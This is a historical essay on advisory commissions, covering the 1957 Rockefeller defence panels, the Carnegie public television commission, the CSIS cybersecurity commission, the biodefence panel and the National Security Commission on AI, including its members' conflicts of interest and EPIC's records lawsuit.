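The Rockefeller Brothers Fund's *1957 Report* (1957) lists an Overall Panel of 29 members besides the chairman. Each of the 29 also served on at least one of seven subpanels, which had other members and their own specialists. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund (1960) reported that more than one hundred people served across all the panels.

Rockefeller picked people who already led organisations. The Overall Panel had two union presidents, the heads of Dartmouth and Notre Dame, and Lester Granger of the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation. The panel was bipartisan and included the prominent Democrats Chester Bowles and Adolf Berle. But several members had close ties to Rockefeller, who chaired it. Oveta Culp Hobby had been his superior at the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, and Dean Rusk was president of the Rockefeller Foundation, which Rockefeller's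 grandfather had created.

The press was unusually well represented, which could help the project get attention. Henry Luce edited *Time* and *Life*, John Cowles ran newspapers in Minneapolis and Des Moines, Hobby edited the *Houston Post*, and Margaret Hickey was an editor at the *Ladies' Home Journal*. David Sarnoff was chairman of RCA, which owned the NBC network.

Some members also had a financial interest in defence. RCA sold electronics to the armed forces. Gordon Dean, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, was a senior vice president of General Dynamics, whose Convair division made the Atlas missile. Laurance Rockefeller, who sat on the military panel, had put venture capital into McDonnell Aircraft.

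At least four people took part in both the Rockefeller and Gaither projects. James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), sat on the Rockefeller project's Overall Panel and on Gaither's advisory panel, and left the Rockefeller project when Eisenhower made him his science adviser. James McCormack, an MIT vice president and former head of Air Force research, was on the Overall Panel and advised the Gaither committee. James Fisk and James Perkins served only on Rockefeller subpanels, and Perkins chaired the one on American democracy. Perkins's role is therefore weak evidence that shared members brought the Gaither committee's ideas about missiles into the Rockefeller report. Fisk's is much stronger evidence, and Killian and McCormack could also have brought those ideas.

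### The military report

The military panel began work in November 1956, eleven months before Sputnik, so the satellite cannot be why Rockefeller set it up. Sputnik does explain why the panel's report came out early, on 5 January 1958, since the Fund had intended to publish everything at the end of the project. The next report followed in April, and the sixth in 1960.

The Harvard Crimson's *Studies Group Seeks $3 Billion Annual Defense Funds Increase*, an Associated Press dispatch sent that evening, reports the two main recommendations. The United States should raise defence spending by about $3 billion each year for the next several years, to halt a "rapidly" deteriorating position in the arms race. It should also put all operational forces under unified commands, each with a strategic mission, and leave the Army, Navy and Air Force responsible only for recruiting, training and supply.

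The spending figure is ambiguous. An extra $3 billion a year above the existing level would add $15 billion over five years, somewhat less than the Gaither committee wanted for deterrence alone. If each year's increase came on top of the last, as the panel probably meant, the total would be $45 billion, about the cost of the whole Gaither programme. The two studies did not propose exactly the same purchases, but Halperin's *The Gaither Committee and the Policy Process* found that the Rockefeller recommendations "closely parallel" the Gaither committee's. In 1961 Halperin had to make the comparison from press accounts and members' testimony, because the Gaither report was still secret.

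The warning about the Soviet lead, which the *New York Times* summed up on its front page as "Arms Rise Urged Lest Reds Seize Lead in 2 Years", was wrong. Two years later the United States was probably ahead. The panel would have been correct if it had made the more cautious claim that Soviet missiles would eventually put American cities within reach of a sudden attack. Members with security clearances could not have published the classified estimates behind the warning, so readers had to trust the panel.

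The proposal for unified commands has lasted. In 1958 the service departments still controlled most operations, so a war plan could depend on what the Navy or the Air Force wanted for itself. Today American forces fight under joint commanders, and the services recruit, train and equip them, which is close to what the panel described. The recommendation didn't depend on counting Soviet missiles, because people who had worked in the Pentagon could see the problem for themselves, much as Robert Sprague could see how few bombers were ready to take off.

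The report's treatment of limited war has held up less well. Kissinger had argued in his 1957 book, *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*, that the United States should be prepared to fight limited wars with small nuclear weapons, and the panel took a similar view in its report, sold to the public in 1958. By about 1960 Kissinger was giving much more weight to conventional forces, partly because nobody could say how a nuclear war would stay limited.

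### What publication bought

The biggest advantage of private money was that the panel could publish its report. The government restricted the Gaither report so tightly that General Lauris Norstad, the supreme commander of NATO, had not seen it, according to a newspaper account of 8 January 1958 that Halperin cites. The Rockefeller panel's report was about to go on sale in bookshops.

The Gaither members who wanted a public campaign met after the November briefing to consider forming a citizens' committee. A leak about the meeting embarrassed Vice President Nixon and made it harder to continue, and the committee was never formed. Gaither himself took no part in the campaign, and said that a report like his was never made public. The Rockefeller project needed nobody's permission and already had a publisher, Doubleday.

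It is unclear how many people read the report. In its short history of the project, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund mentions a book for a general audience that "sold over 400,000 copies". The figure seems to come from the Fund's report for 1957, which gives 400,000 as the number of copies *printed*, in two editions, of the military report alone. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund (1959) put the distribution of all five reports then published at about 500,000, including copies that organisations handed out. The combined volume, *Prospect for America*, did not appear until 1961, so it cannot be the book that reached 400,000 by the middle of 1958. Even so, these numbers are remarkable for a study of defence organisation and strategy.

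The Fund worked to get the reports read. According to the Rockefeller Brothers Fund's *1958 Report* (1958), it produced a study guide for teachers and discussion groups, and television and radio programmes covered the reports. The National Education Association distributed 35,000 copies of the education report to its member associations in 40 states. Copies also reached senior officials. The CIA director's files contain a 1959 report from the project and the *Letter to Mr. Laurence S. Rockefeller from Allen W. Dulles*.

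But publicity had limits. The journalist Samuel Lubell, whose findings Halperin quotes, interviewed people around the country soon after the second Sputnik in November 1957. Most paraphrased what Eisenhower had said, and few repeated the criticisms from newspaper editorials, scientists and members of Congress. The interviews predate the Rockefeller report, so they cannot measure its effect, but they are a reason to doubt that hundreds of thousands of copies moved public opinion very far while the President disagreed.

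Money could not buy better intelligence either, since only the government could photograph Soviet launch sites.

### Did Eisenhower adopt the recommendations?

The case that the Rockefeller report influenced Eisenhower rests mainly on his State of the Union address of 9 January 1958. He put defence reorganisation at the top of his list of tasks, promised to speed up work on missiles, submarines and warning systems, and asked for more support for science and education. These proposals resembled those in the Rockefeller report, which was in circulation that week.

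Eisenhower's defence programme came only four days after the Rockefeller report, but it had taken longer than that to write. The National Security Council had by then been considering the Gaither proposals for two months, and reporters already knew that the defence budget was going up. In the same column as its story on the Rockefeller report, The Harvard Crimson printed another Associated Press item from 5 January, about Democrats who opposed Eisenhower's expected plan to pay for an increase in defence spending with cuts at home. A third item quoted Senator Henry Jackson, who wanted at least 100 missile submarines.

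Rockefeller or Killian may have told the White House privately what the panel would say. But even an early draft would have been one of many sources of similar advice. According to Maxwell Taylor, the Army's chief of staff at the time, the Joint Chiefs and the council had often discussed most of the Gaither report's strategic ideas, before and after Eisenhower received it. The Rockefeller panel repeated many of those ideas.

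The spending figures are harder to reconcile with the claim. National defence spending rose by about $3 billion between fiscal 1958 and fiscal 1961, the last budget year that began under Eisenhower. The panel had wanted it to rise by roughly that much every year. Eisenhower accepted several of the panel's proposed purchases but rejected its view of how much more the country needed to spend.

The strongest case for the panel's influence is the reorganisation of the Defense Department. The Defense Reorganization Act of August 1958 took the service departments out of the operational chain of command, so that orders ran from the President and the secretary of defense to the unified commands. This was close to what the panel had proposed. However, Eisenhower had commanded joint forces in Europe during the Second World War and had long wanted the services under tighter central control. The Gaither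 report also contained reorganisation proposals, and Halperin credits it with some of the 1958 changes.

If Rockefeller influenced the 1958 Act, he could also have done so through an official committee, as easily as through a published report. From 1953 he had chaired the President's Advisory Committee on Government Organization, a three-man body that included Eisenhower's brother Milton. By Rockefeller's account, the committee was behind 13 major reorganisations that the President sent to Congress, all of which survived there. The report probably helped to make the 1958 reform respectable in public, which mattered because Congress had to vote on it, but it would be hard to show that the report did more.

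### The other panels

Most of the project had nothing to do with weapons. The table gives the subpanels and what became of their work.

| Subject | Led by | Report | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign policy | Dean Rusk | *The Mid-Century Challenge to U.S. Foreign Policy* | 1959 |
| Military security | Henry Kissinger | *International Security: The Military Aspect* | January 1958 |
| Foreign economic policy | Milton Katz | *Foreign Economic Policy for the Twentieth Century* | 1958 |
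| The American economy | Thomas McCabe | *The Challenge to America* | April 1958 |
| Education | John Gardner | *The Pursuit of Excellence* | 1958 |
| Democracy | James Perkins | *The Power of the Democratic Idea* | 1960 |
| Moral framework of national purpose | Richard McKeon | Written by Robert Heilbroner | Never |

These reports were calmer than the military one. The foreign policy panel saw a world "astir with something more profound" than the clash between the Soviet Union and the United States, and the foreign economic policy panel treated poverty in newly independent countries as a problem in itself. The latter panel's report appeared in Spanish, Portuguese and Japanese, with the Organization of American States as the main outside sponsor. The whole series gave a much broader view of what the country needed than the military report alone, which had made the front page.

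The seventh panel had the vaguest subject. McKeon was a philosopher at the University of Chicago, and Heilbroner was an economist with a large popular readership. The Fund never published their report, and its 1960 summary mentions only six. As a private sponsor, the Fund was free to withhold the report, and the public had no right to see it.

The Fund later used the project's name for a study of theatre, music and dance, chaired by John D. Rockefeller 3rd. The study concluded that the performing arts could not support themselves through ticket sales, and that private donors and all levels of government should give more (Rockefeller Brothers Fund, 1964). This study was published in March 1965.

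### From the panels into office

Many of the members later held high office. Kennedy made Rusk secretary of state, Bowles under secretary of state and Roswell Gilpatric, a lawyer on the military panel, deputy secretary of defense. Gardner became Lyndon Johnson's secretary of health, education and welfare in 1965. Arthur Burns, an economist on the Overall Panel, became chairman of the Federal Reserve in 1970. Kissinger was Nixon's national security adviser from 1969 and secretary of state from 1973, and Nelson Rockefeller became vice president under Gerald Ford in 1974.

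This is weaker evidence of the project's influence than it appears, because Rockefeller had chosen people who were already candidates for such jobs. Bowles had been an ambassador and a governor, and Gilpatric had been under secretary of the Air Force. The panels probably gave their members a set of shared arguments, and introduced some of them to one another, before they had to make decisions.

Kissinger's case is different, because Rockefeller's money continued to support his work. Empire ADC's *Nelson A. Rockefeller personal papers, DNA, Series G, 1958-1968*, an archival guide, describes a research group whose staff were on Rockefeller's personal payroll. After directing a study that the Fund paid for and that was meant for the whole country, Kissinger advised Rockefeller as head of the group's foreign policy side.

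The studies also entered national politics with Rockefeller. The Eisenhower Library's summary of his 1967 interview lists both their use in the 1960 presidential debates and the "Fourteen Points" on which he sought Nixon's agreement that summer. Charles Percy, a member of the Overall Panel, chaired the committee that wrote the Republican platform. More than sixty years later, the SCSP wrote of the Rockefeller panels on its *Special Studies Project* page that "their work inspired our action".

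In October 1961 Gilpatric gave the speech that did most to end public belief in a missile gap. He said that even after a surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could deliver in a first strike. Less than four years earlier, the panel he sat on had warned that the country was falling behind.

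## What have privately funded commissions achieved in broadcasting, cybersecurity and biodefence?

Three later commissions judged their problems better than the missile panels did, but their success in changing policy varied. The Carnegie Commission on Educational Television reported in January 1967, and its main proposal became law that November, but without the independent funding meant to limit politicians' influence. In 2008 a commission on cybersecurity called for a new White House office, but President Obama created a weaker post. In 2015 a panel on biodefence warned that the country was unprepared for an epidemic, as COVID-19 later showed. Before the pandemic, the government had acted on some of the panel's advice, including a request for more money for the kinds of drugs and vaccines that several of the panel's donors made.

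### The Carnegie commission and public television

By the early 1960s, American educational television had plenty of reserved channels but little money. The Ford Foundation, its largest benefactor, could not support the stations for ever, and many broadcasters feared that federal money would bring federal control of their programmes. *A History of Public Broadcasting* (Behrens, 2000) traces the Carnegie commission to a conference on the problem in December 1964. At the conference, Ralph Lowell, who had helped start the Boston station WGBH, proposed a national study. He and a colleague took the idea to John Gardner, the Carnegie Corporation's president, who had led the Rockefeller panel on education. Gardner committed $500,000, and President Johnson endorsed the project.

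James Killian, who had taken part in both the Gaither and Rockefeller studies, chaired the 15-member commission. Oveta Culp Hobby, another member, had also been on the Rockefeller project's Overall Panel. Other members included the novelist Ralph Ellison, the pianist Rudolf Serkin, the president of Polaroid and a vice president of the car workers' union. Some members had ties to broadcasting. Lee DuBridge was a leading figure at the educational station in Los Angeles, and J. C. Kellam ran the Texas company that held the Johnson family's broadcasting interests.

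According to the preface to the Carnegie Commission on Educational Television's *Carnegie I* (1967), the foundation that funded the commission let its members set their own terms of reference. The foundation had nothing to sell and would receive none of the money they might recommend. The stations stood to receive that money, and people from the stations had proposed the study, so their interest in the outcome was a greater concern than the foundation's.

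The members, their staff or their correspondents visited 92 of the 124 educational stations on the air in 1965, and a consulting firm estimated what a national system would cost. Any member of Congress could check the diagnosis by calling the local station and asking about its budget.

*Public Television* (1967), the report of the Carnegie Commission on Educational Television, made 12 recommendations. By far the most important was to create a non-profit corporation, outside the government, to pay for programmes and link stations together. The commission would have been "most reluctant" to recommend the rest of its plan without the corporation. To protect the corporation from political pressure, the commission proposed a tax on new television sets, which manufacturers would pay into a trust fund. The tax would start at 2% and rise to no more than 5%. The President would choose only half of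 the corporation's board.

The table compares these proposals with Congress' *Public Broadcasting Act of 1967* (1967) and the first money that followed.

| | Commission's proposal | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| New body | Corporation for Public Television | Corporation for Public Broadcasting, also non-profit and outside the government |
| Source of money | Tax on television sets, held in a trust fund | Annual appropriations |
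| Amount | About $40 million in the first year, rising to $100 million a year | $9 million authorised for fiscal 1969, of which Congress appropriated $5 million |
| Board | 12 members: the President appoints six, who choose the other six | 15 members, all appointed by the President with the Senate's consent, and no more than eight from one party |
| Radio | Left out | Included |
| Political content | No special rule among the 12 recommendations | "Objectivity and balance" on controversial subjects; no editorials by stations |

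Johnson's proposal, sent to Congress a month after the report came out, had already dropped the divided board and postponed the question of long-term funding. Bill Moyers, a former Johnson aide, recalls in *Wilbur Mills to LBJ* (2006) that the President liked the idea of the tax and pressed it on Wilbur Mills, who chaired the House committee where all tax bills had to start. Mills replied, in Moyers's paraphrase, that Congress did not give people money without strings attached. Moyers was remembering a private conversation almost forty years later, after a long career in public television, so the details may be unreliable. But Behrens gives much the same explanation, that legislators dislike such taxes because they are hard to control.

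The commission was lucky in its timing. The 1962 law that helped stations buy equipment expired in 1967, according to a recording in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Senate Communications Subcommittee Hearings*, so Congress had to consider the subject anyway. The members also worked hard to promote their report. They met the chairmen of important committees, and Senator Edward Kennedy arranged for them to meet 22 senators. They visited David Sarnoff of RCA, which made television sets, and Frank Stanton of CBS, who offered a million dollars. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (2017), the commission had worked closely with Johnson's staff throughout.

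Without the Carnegie Commission, Congress might well have renewed some aid for the stations, but it is much less likely to have created a national corporation in the same year. The radio provisions did not come from the commission. Educational radio stations had commissioned their own hurried report, *The Hidden Medium*, and lobbied to be included, which many television broadcasters opposed.

Later events showed that the commission had been right to worry about funding. President Nixon, angry about public television's political coverage, vetoed the corporation's funding bill in 1972. A second Carnegie panel, the Carnegie Commission on the Future of Public Broadcasting, was still looking for a way to pay for the system in *A Public Trust* (1979). Poynter's *Corporation for Public Broadcasting to close after Congress pulls funding* (2025) reports that in July 2025, at President Trump's request,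 Congress took back $1.07 billion it had already approved for the next two years. In January 2026 the corporation's board voted to dissolve it, and the Corporation for Public Broadcasting's *CPB Press Release, 1-5-26* (2026) blamed the loss of funding and "sustained political attacks".

A trust fund would have made this harder but not impossible. Congress reserved the right to repeal or amend the 1967 Act at any time, and a majority willing to take back money it had already approved could also have repealed a tax.

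The stations have so far survived the corporation's closure. MPR News' *Rage-giving, innovation and cuts* (2026) found that they had laid off more than 500 people in a year, but NPR, the national radio network, had lost only two of its 244 member stations. Federal money had made up 8 to 10 percent of the average public radio station's budget, and a larger share for television stations. Donors replaced much of that money, although the head of one Los Angeles station said giving was already falling back towards its earlier level.

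### A cybersecurity plan for the next president

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, set up its commission before the 2008 presidential election to have a plan ready for whoever won. CSIS's *Commission on Cyber Security for the 44th Presidency* (2008) concluded that American defences had improved over the previous five years but that "our opponents in cyberspace have made even greater progress".

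The funding of this commission is less clear than that of the other two. CSIS raises money from foundations, governments and companies, including technology and defence firms. Two of the four co-chairs were members of Congress, the Democrat James Langevin and the Republican Michael McCaul. The others were Scott Charney, a vice president of Microsoft, and Harry Raduege, a retired Air Force general who had joined the consultancy Deloitte. Both companies could expect business from a government that took cybersecurity more seriously.

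Lewis's *Securing Cyberspace for the 44th Presidency* lists three main findings: cybersecurity had become one of the country's major security problems, any response had to respect privacy and civil liberties, and only a comprehensive strategy covering both foreign and domestic policy would improve matters. It would be hard to prove any of these wrong. The commission did not say how many attacks to expect or when, so nobody can check its warning against events, as they can with the Gaither committee's timetable.

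The commission proposed that the President create a National Office for Cyberspace in the White House, led by an official with the rank of assistant to the president. It also recommended that the government regulate the security of critical infrastructure, arguing that market forces alone would not make it safe enough. This was an unusual recommendation from a panel co-chaired by a Microsoft executive. It only partly went against Microsoft's interests, though, because the rules would have applied mainly to power companies and other infrastructure operators, and much less to software firms.

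Obama ordered a review of cyber policy soon after taking office and published it in May 2009. That December he appointed a cybersecurity coordinator, but as a special assistant, a rank lower than the commission wanted. The coordinator joined the National Security Council staff rather than running a new office. In 2010 the House voted to create such an office in the annual defence bill, but the final law left it out.

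The recommendation to regulate was less successful. The Obama administration asked Congress in 2011 for new powers over critical infrastructure, but the main bill failed in the Senate in 2012, even after its sponsors had made the standards voluntary. Obama issued an executive order in 2013 that led to a set of voluntary standards. The call for a strategy had better results than the call for regulation, as the administration published a strategy for international cyber policy in 2011.

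It is hard to say how much of this came from the commission. President Bush had begun a large cybersecurity initiative in January 2008, and the commission advised building on it. A new president would probably have reviewed the subject anyway. CSIS's *Commission on Cybersecurity for the 44th Presidency* (2013) credited the administration with "a serious effort" but added that "there is much to be done". In 2014 CSIS convened a new task force to prepare advice for the next president.

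Later events supported the general warning. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had stolen the personal records of more than 21 million people from its personnel office. The next year Obama set up an official commission on cybersecurity. It produced 16 recommendations and 53 action items, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Securing Cyberspace*, but he received them only weeks before leaving office.

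Congress finally created the White House office in January 2021, when it established the post of national cyber director. The immediate cause was the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a statutory body that Congress had set up in the same defence act as the NSCAI. Langevin and three other serving members of Congress sat on the commission, so it could put its proposals directly into the defence bill. In a memo on the commission's lessons, the think tank FDD (2025) says an executive director and staff with long experience on Capitol Hill are critical. The 2008 commission, which had two members of Congress among its chairs, had proposed the same basic idea, but getting it enacted took another commission and twelve years.

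### The biodefence panel and its donors

The Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense began work in 2014 and later became the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. Nobody in government had asked for it. "We provided this charge to ourselves," its members wrote in *A National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2015). The chairs were Joseph Lieberman, a former senator who had led the Senate's homeland security committee, and Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security. The other members were Tom Daschle, a former Senate majority leader; Donna Shalala, a former health secretary; Kenneth Wainstein, a former White House homeland security adviser; and James Greenwood, a former congressman who then ran BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association.

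BIO was also a donor. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Sponsors / Donors* page lists it as a past supporter, along with Emergent, SIGA, PharmAthene and Elusys, and Bavarian Nordic as a current one. All five companies developed vaccines or drugs against anthrax or smallpox. Few people buy such products in normal times, so their makers depend heavily on the US government, which stockpiles them in case of an attack. Two universities and two foundations also gave money.

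The largest known donor was Open Philanthropy, which had no products to sell and wanted to reduce the risk of catastrophic pandemics. Now called Coefficient Giving, it is a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave $300,000 in 2015, half the budget of the panel's first phase, and $1.8 million for the second. Honoraria for the panel's members made up 17% of the second-phase budget. Open Philanthropy gave about $2.6 million more in January 2018 and $2.97 million in 2020, and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense later announced another $5.2 million from the same donor. The grants total almost $13 million.

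The panel warned that the country was "dangerously vulnerable" to biological events, whether from states, terrorists or nature. It thought the main cause was the lack of a single leader. The members admitted that, as former officials, they shared responsibility for the failings they described, which makes their criticism more believable. But four earlier commissions, named in the preface, had made the same criticism between 2001 and 2008, and the panel complained that the problem persisted.

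### Did the government ignore the warning?

The panel made 33 recommendations and listed 100 action items, according to CIDRAP's *Panel report recommends blueprint for fixing biodefense gaps* (2015). The government had acted on some of the most important before COVID-19 appeared, although people who credit the panel with predicting the pandemic often say that nobody listened. The table shows the first four recommendations, which dealt with leadership, and one on money.

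| Recommendation | Position in January 2020 |
|---|---|
| 1. Put the vice president in charge, with authority over budgets | Rejected |
| 2. Set up a White House coordination council under the vice president | Partly adopted: a cabinet-level committee from 2018, chaired by the health secretary |
| 3. Write a national biodefence strategy | Adopted in September 2018 |
| 4. Unify the biodefence budget | Begun: agencies had started to pool data on their programmes |
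| 28a. Provide more money for medical countermeasures | Adopted from fiscal 2016 |

The best evidence of the panel's influence concerns the strategy. In 2016 the House version of the defence bill and a separate Senate bill both contained wording similar to the panel's proposals for a strategy and a council. Open Philanthropy thought it reasonable to credit the panel, but accepted that similar bills might have appeared without it. Its assessment relied on material from the panel's staff, who also reviewed the text before publication, but anyone can check the similarity of wording. The final defence act required a strategy, and the Trump administration published one.

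In February 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the agencies carrying out the strategy had no clear process for making joint decisions and had not settled who was responsible for what. The panel had identified much the same weakness in 2015, but the government adopted the strategy without appointing anyone who could enforce it.

The Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense (2019) listed its successes up to the spring of 2016, with the number of the recommendation beside each one. The list included the doubling of the fund that buys countermeasures for the stockpile, which was the result that mattered most to the companies among the panel's donors. But Obama had asked for a large increase in February 2015, and the panel's report came out on 28 October, four weeks after the start of the fiscal year in question. The report can hardly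 have caused the request, though the panel may have helped in private, since it had been holding meetings for months.

Other items on the list are also doubtful. One is a bill to encourage new countermeasures that had passed a Senate committee but had not become law. Another is that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had begun planning to place emergency supplies in New York. The claimed progress covers six of the 100 numbered action items, and none of the six is about leadership. The list also includes a claimed 129,462,196 "media impressions" for the launch. A count like this shows that people heard about a report, and perhaps that its advice was already popular.

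COVID-19 confirmed the panel's general warning. The panel had asked for better protective equipment for emergency workers, more support for hospitals and steady funding for local health departments, and shortages of masks and tests in the spring of 2020 showed that these measures were needed. But the warning covered nearly every source of biological danger and gave no date or probability for an epidemic, so almost any serious outbreak would have confirmed it.

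The pandemic also offered a rough test of the panel's preferred remedy, which was to put the vice president in charge. Trump gave Vice President Pence responsibility for the federal response on 26 February 2020, but it remained badly coordinated. The panel could fairly answer that it had wanted a vice president with years to prepare and control over budgets, and that Pence had neither. Still, the result is a reason to doubt the panel's argument that the lack of a leader was the root of the whole problem. Even a leader appointed in 2016 would have needed money from Congress to stockpile masks, and could not have made a president take an interest in biodefence.

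The commission has since published its own study of how its 2015 advice would have changed the early response (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2023). Its executive director submitted the study to a House committee with her testimony. Because the commission depends on donations, it has an interest in finding that its advice would have helped, so an outside study would be more persuasive.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense has had a similar record since the pandemic. The commission says that the Biden administration based its September 2021 pandemic plan on one of its reports, but Congress never provided most of the $65 billion in that plan. In December 2022 Congress created a permanent White House office for pandemic policy, led by a director rather than the vice president. The commission updated its advice in *The National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2024). The second Trump administration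 then left the new office largely empty. Gerald Parker, one of the commission's original ex officio members, ran biosecurity policy at the White House for part of 2025 before resigning.

### Why the results differed

Funding sources are a poor guide to which of these commissions were right. The biodefence panel had the donors with the most to gain, yet its warning was sound, while the government-funded Gaither committee got its missile timetable badly wrong. Donors' interests are more useful for deciding which recommendations to examine closely. For example, a company that makes anthrax vaccine gains a great deal from a larger stockpile fund, but nothing directly from having the vice president chair a council.

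Accuracy seems to depend more on whether outsiders could check the claim. Carnegie's members could visit television stations, and the biodefence panel could ask hospitals and health departments how ready they were. The missile panels could not check Soviet forces in this way, though the Gaither committee could check American bombers. The later commissions also had a much easier task, because they mostly described weaknesses at home rather than predicting what a rival would build and by when.

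What became law depended heavily on whether a suitable bill was available. The Carnegie commission made one central proposal, an existing law was expiring, and the president sent Congress a bill within weeks. Congress provided for both the biodefence strategy and the national cyber director in the defence act it passes every year. Even then, legislators kept control of what they valued. They were willing to create a broadcasting corporation but kept their yearly vote on its funding, and no defence bill has put a vice president in charge of epidemics.

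## Who sat on the National Security Commission on AI, and how have its warnings held up?

The NSCAI was a publicly funded government body, and members of Congress chose 12 of its 15 commissioners. Four commissioners were serving executives of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and the chairman, Eric Schmidt, invested in AI companies while he held the post. In March 2021 the commission warned that the United States was not ready for AI and that China could overtake it within a decade. By December 2026 China had not done so, though its best models were only months behind. The commission was right that the United States depended dangerously on chips from Taiwan, but wrong about how much federal research money the country would need to stay ahead.

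### What Congress asked for

The 2018 law directed the commission to consider "the methods and means necessary to advance the development" of AI for national security. It listed nine subjects, including competitiveness, foreign investment, research, the workforce and shared data, and added a tenth for anything else the members thought relevant. Ethics and the risks of military AI were two of the nine. Congress had therefore already decided that the country should develop more AI, and it would have asked a panel with quite different members the same question of how to do so.

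Congress paid for the commission with $10 million of the Defense Department's money, although the commission was not part of the department, as the federal judge Trevor McFadden explained in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The commission was late with both its first report, due within 180 days, and its interim report, due in August 2019.

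Some of the commission's early plans are public because a privacy group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), sued for them. EPIC's *Organizational Documents* (2020) include a proposal for five working groups, two of them on "maintaining global leadership". The planners listed "overcoming privacy concerns" under a third group, on the economy, and "how to accelerate acceptance and excitement" under a fourth, on preparing citizens. These were only proposals, but whoever wrote them saw public doubts about AI as an obstacle rather than as evidence to consider.

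### The commissioners

The secretary of defense appointed two members and the secretary of commerce one. The chair and the senior minority-party member of six congressional committees each appointed one, so legislators from each party chose six. According to the NSCAI's list, the Republican Mac Thornberry picked Schmidt, who had worn a staff badge at Hillary Clinton's election-night party in 2016. The Democrat Jack Reed picked Robert Work. Inside Defense reported that Senator Mark Warner first chose Senator Martin Heinrich, but withdrew the nomination and appointed Chris Darby. That left the commission without a serving legislator, while the Cyberspace Solarium Commission had four.

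Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011, then chaired it and its parent company, Alphabet, until January 2018. He left Alphabet's board in June 2019 but stayed on for some months as a technical adviser. He also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon on technology. The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022) dates his change of mind about China to sometime between 2018 and 2021, when he came to see competition with China as the defining event of the rest of his life. The change had probably begun earlier, since in November 2017 he told a Washington audience that the Chinese government planned to catch up with the United States in AI by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030.

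Work, the vice chair, had been deputy secretary of defense until 2017 and was known for a strategy to regain the American military's lead through new technology. He owned a consultancy, sat on the board of Raytheon, the missile maker, and was a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. In a quotation the commission's staff collected for its early publicity, he said China was "all in, from the top leadership down to the commanders in the field".

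The four serving executives were Safra Catz, who ran Oracle; Andy Jassy, head of Amazon Web Services; Eric Horvitz, director of Microsoft's research laboratories; and Andrew Moore, head of Google's cloud AI business. Their companies were rivals in cloud computing, and the Pentagon was then choosing a supplier for JEDI, a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Oracle sued over the terms in December 2018, and Amazon sued a year later, after the Pentagon chose Microsoft. All four companies could support more government spending on the cloud, but none would have wanted the commission to help a rival.

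The remaining members were:

- Chris Darby, chief executive of In-Q-Tel, a venture capital firm that the CIA backs, and Gilman Louie, who had founded it and now had his own venture firm;
- William Mark of SRI International and Kenneth Ford of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, both non-profit research organisations;
- Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory;
- Katharina McFarland, a former Pentagon procurement chief who worked for a defence consultancy;
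- José-Marie Griffiths, president of Dakota State University;
- Mignon Clyburn, a former member of the Federal Communications Commission;
- Jason Matheny, a former head of research for the intelligence agencies, who had just founded a centre at Georgetown University with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest known donor to the biodefence commission.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, describes the members in an interview with Hendrix in *AI and National Security* as "basically current and former CEOs and other senior managers of big tech companies". That is true of only a third of them. Her broader objection, that the commission was not independent, is stronger. Most of the others worked for organisations that sold to the security agencies, invested for them or did research for them. Nobody came from a civil liberties group, and Clyburn was the only member whose career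 had mainly been in regulating companies for the public's benefit.

The staff were more mixed. The executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, was a career official who had worked at the Pentagon and the White House, and government departments lent civilians and serving officers. The NSCAI's *Staff List* also thanks about 60 outside contributors, including Thomas Kalil, chief innovation officer of Schmidt Futures, the chairman's philanthropic organisation.

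### The ethics rules

The law made the commissioners federal employees for as long as the commission lasted, but they kept their outside jobs. They fit the category of "special government employee" (SGE), which the U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *2024 Agency Ethics Program Questionnaire* defines as someone who serves no more than 130 days in any 365, including part-time commissioners. According to the Department of Defense's *Ethics Guide for SGEs* (2024), they must obey criminal conflict-of-interest laws. They may not take part "personally and substantially" in official matters that affect their own finances, and the law limits how they can represent others before the government during and after their service.

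These laws are a poor fit for a commission. The main one applies only to a "particular matter", such as a contract, a grant or a rule for one industry, and advice that the government should spend more on AI is usually too general to count. An exemption also lets members of advisory committees act on general measures that would benefit their employers, as long as the employer gains no more than similar companies do. Jassy could therefore vote for more government cloud computing, which would also help Google and Microsoft, but he could not vote on a contract for Amazon.

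Disclosure was also weak. Each commissioner filed an ethics form, usually 7 to 11 pages long, according to the journalist Jonathan Guyer in *The American Prospect*. Schmidt's was 38 pages. The government withheld it in full, Winters reports in *Playing Both Sides* (2022), so the public could not see what the chairman had declared.

### EPIC's lawsuit

In February 2019 EPIC asked the Defense Department for expedited release of the commission's records. The department acknowledged the request six days later but refused to expedite it. In September EPIC wrote to the commission directly, which acknowledged the letter but sent no records. EPIC sued on 27 September. By EPIC's count, the commission had already held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings, all in private, without publishing agendas or minutes.

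McFadden refused in October to order an immediate release, because EPIC had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. But the hearing revealed that the commission had no system for answering Freedom of Information Act requests. The government argued that the commission didn't need one, because the Act covers only agencies and an advisory commission was not an agency.

On 3 December McFadden ruled against the government. The Act covers any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had used those words to create the commission. Congress had also expressly exempted the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in the same law, so it knew how to write an exemption. The government had invited the judge not to read the Act literally, which he compared to "a stranger offering candy to a child". The commission began to release records in January 2020, and in March the court told it to process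 800 pages a month.

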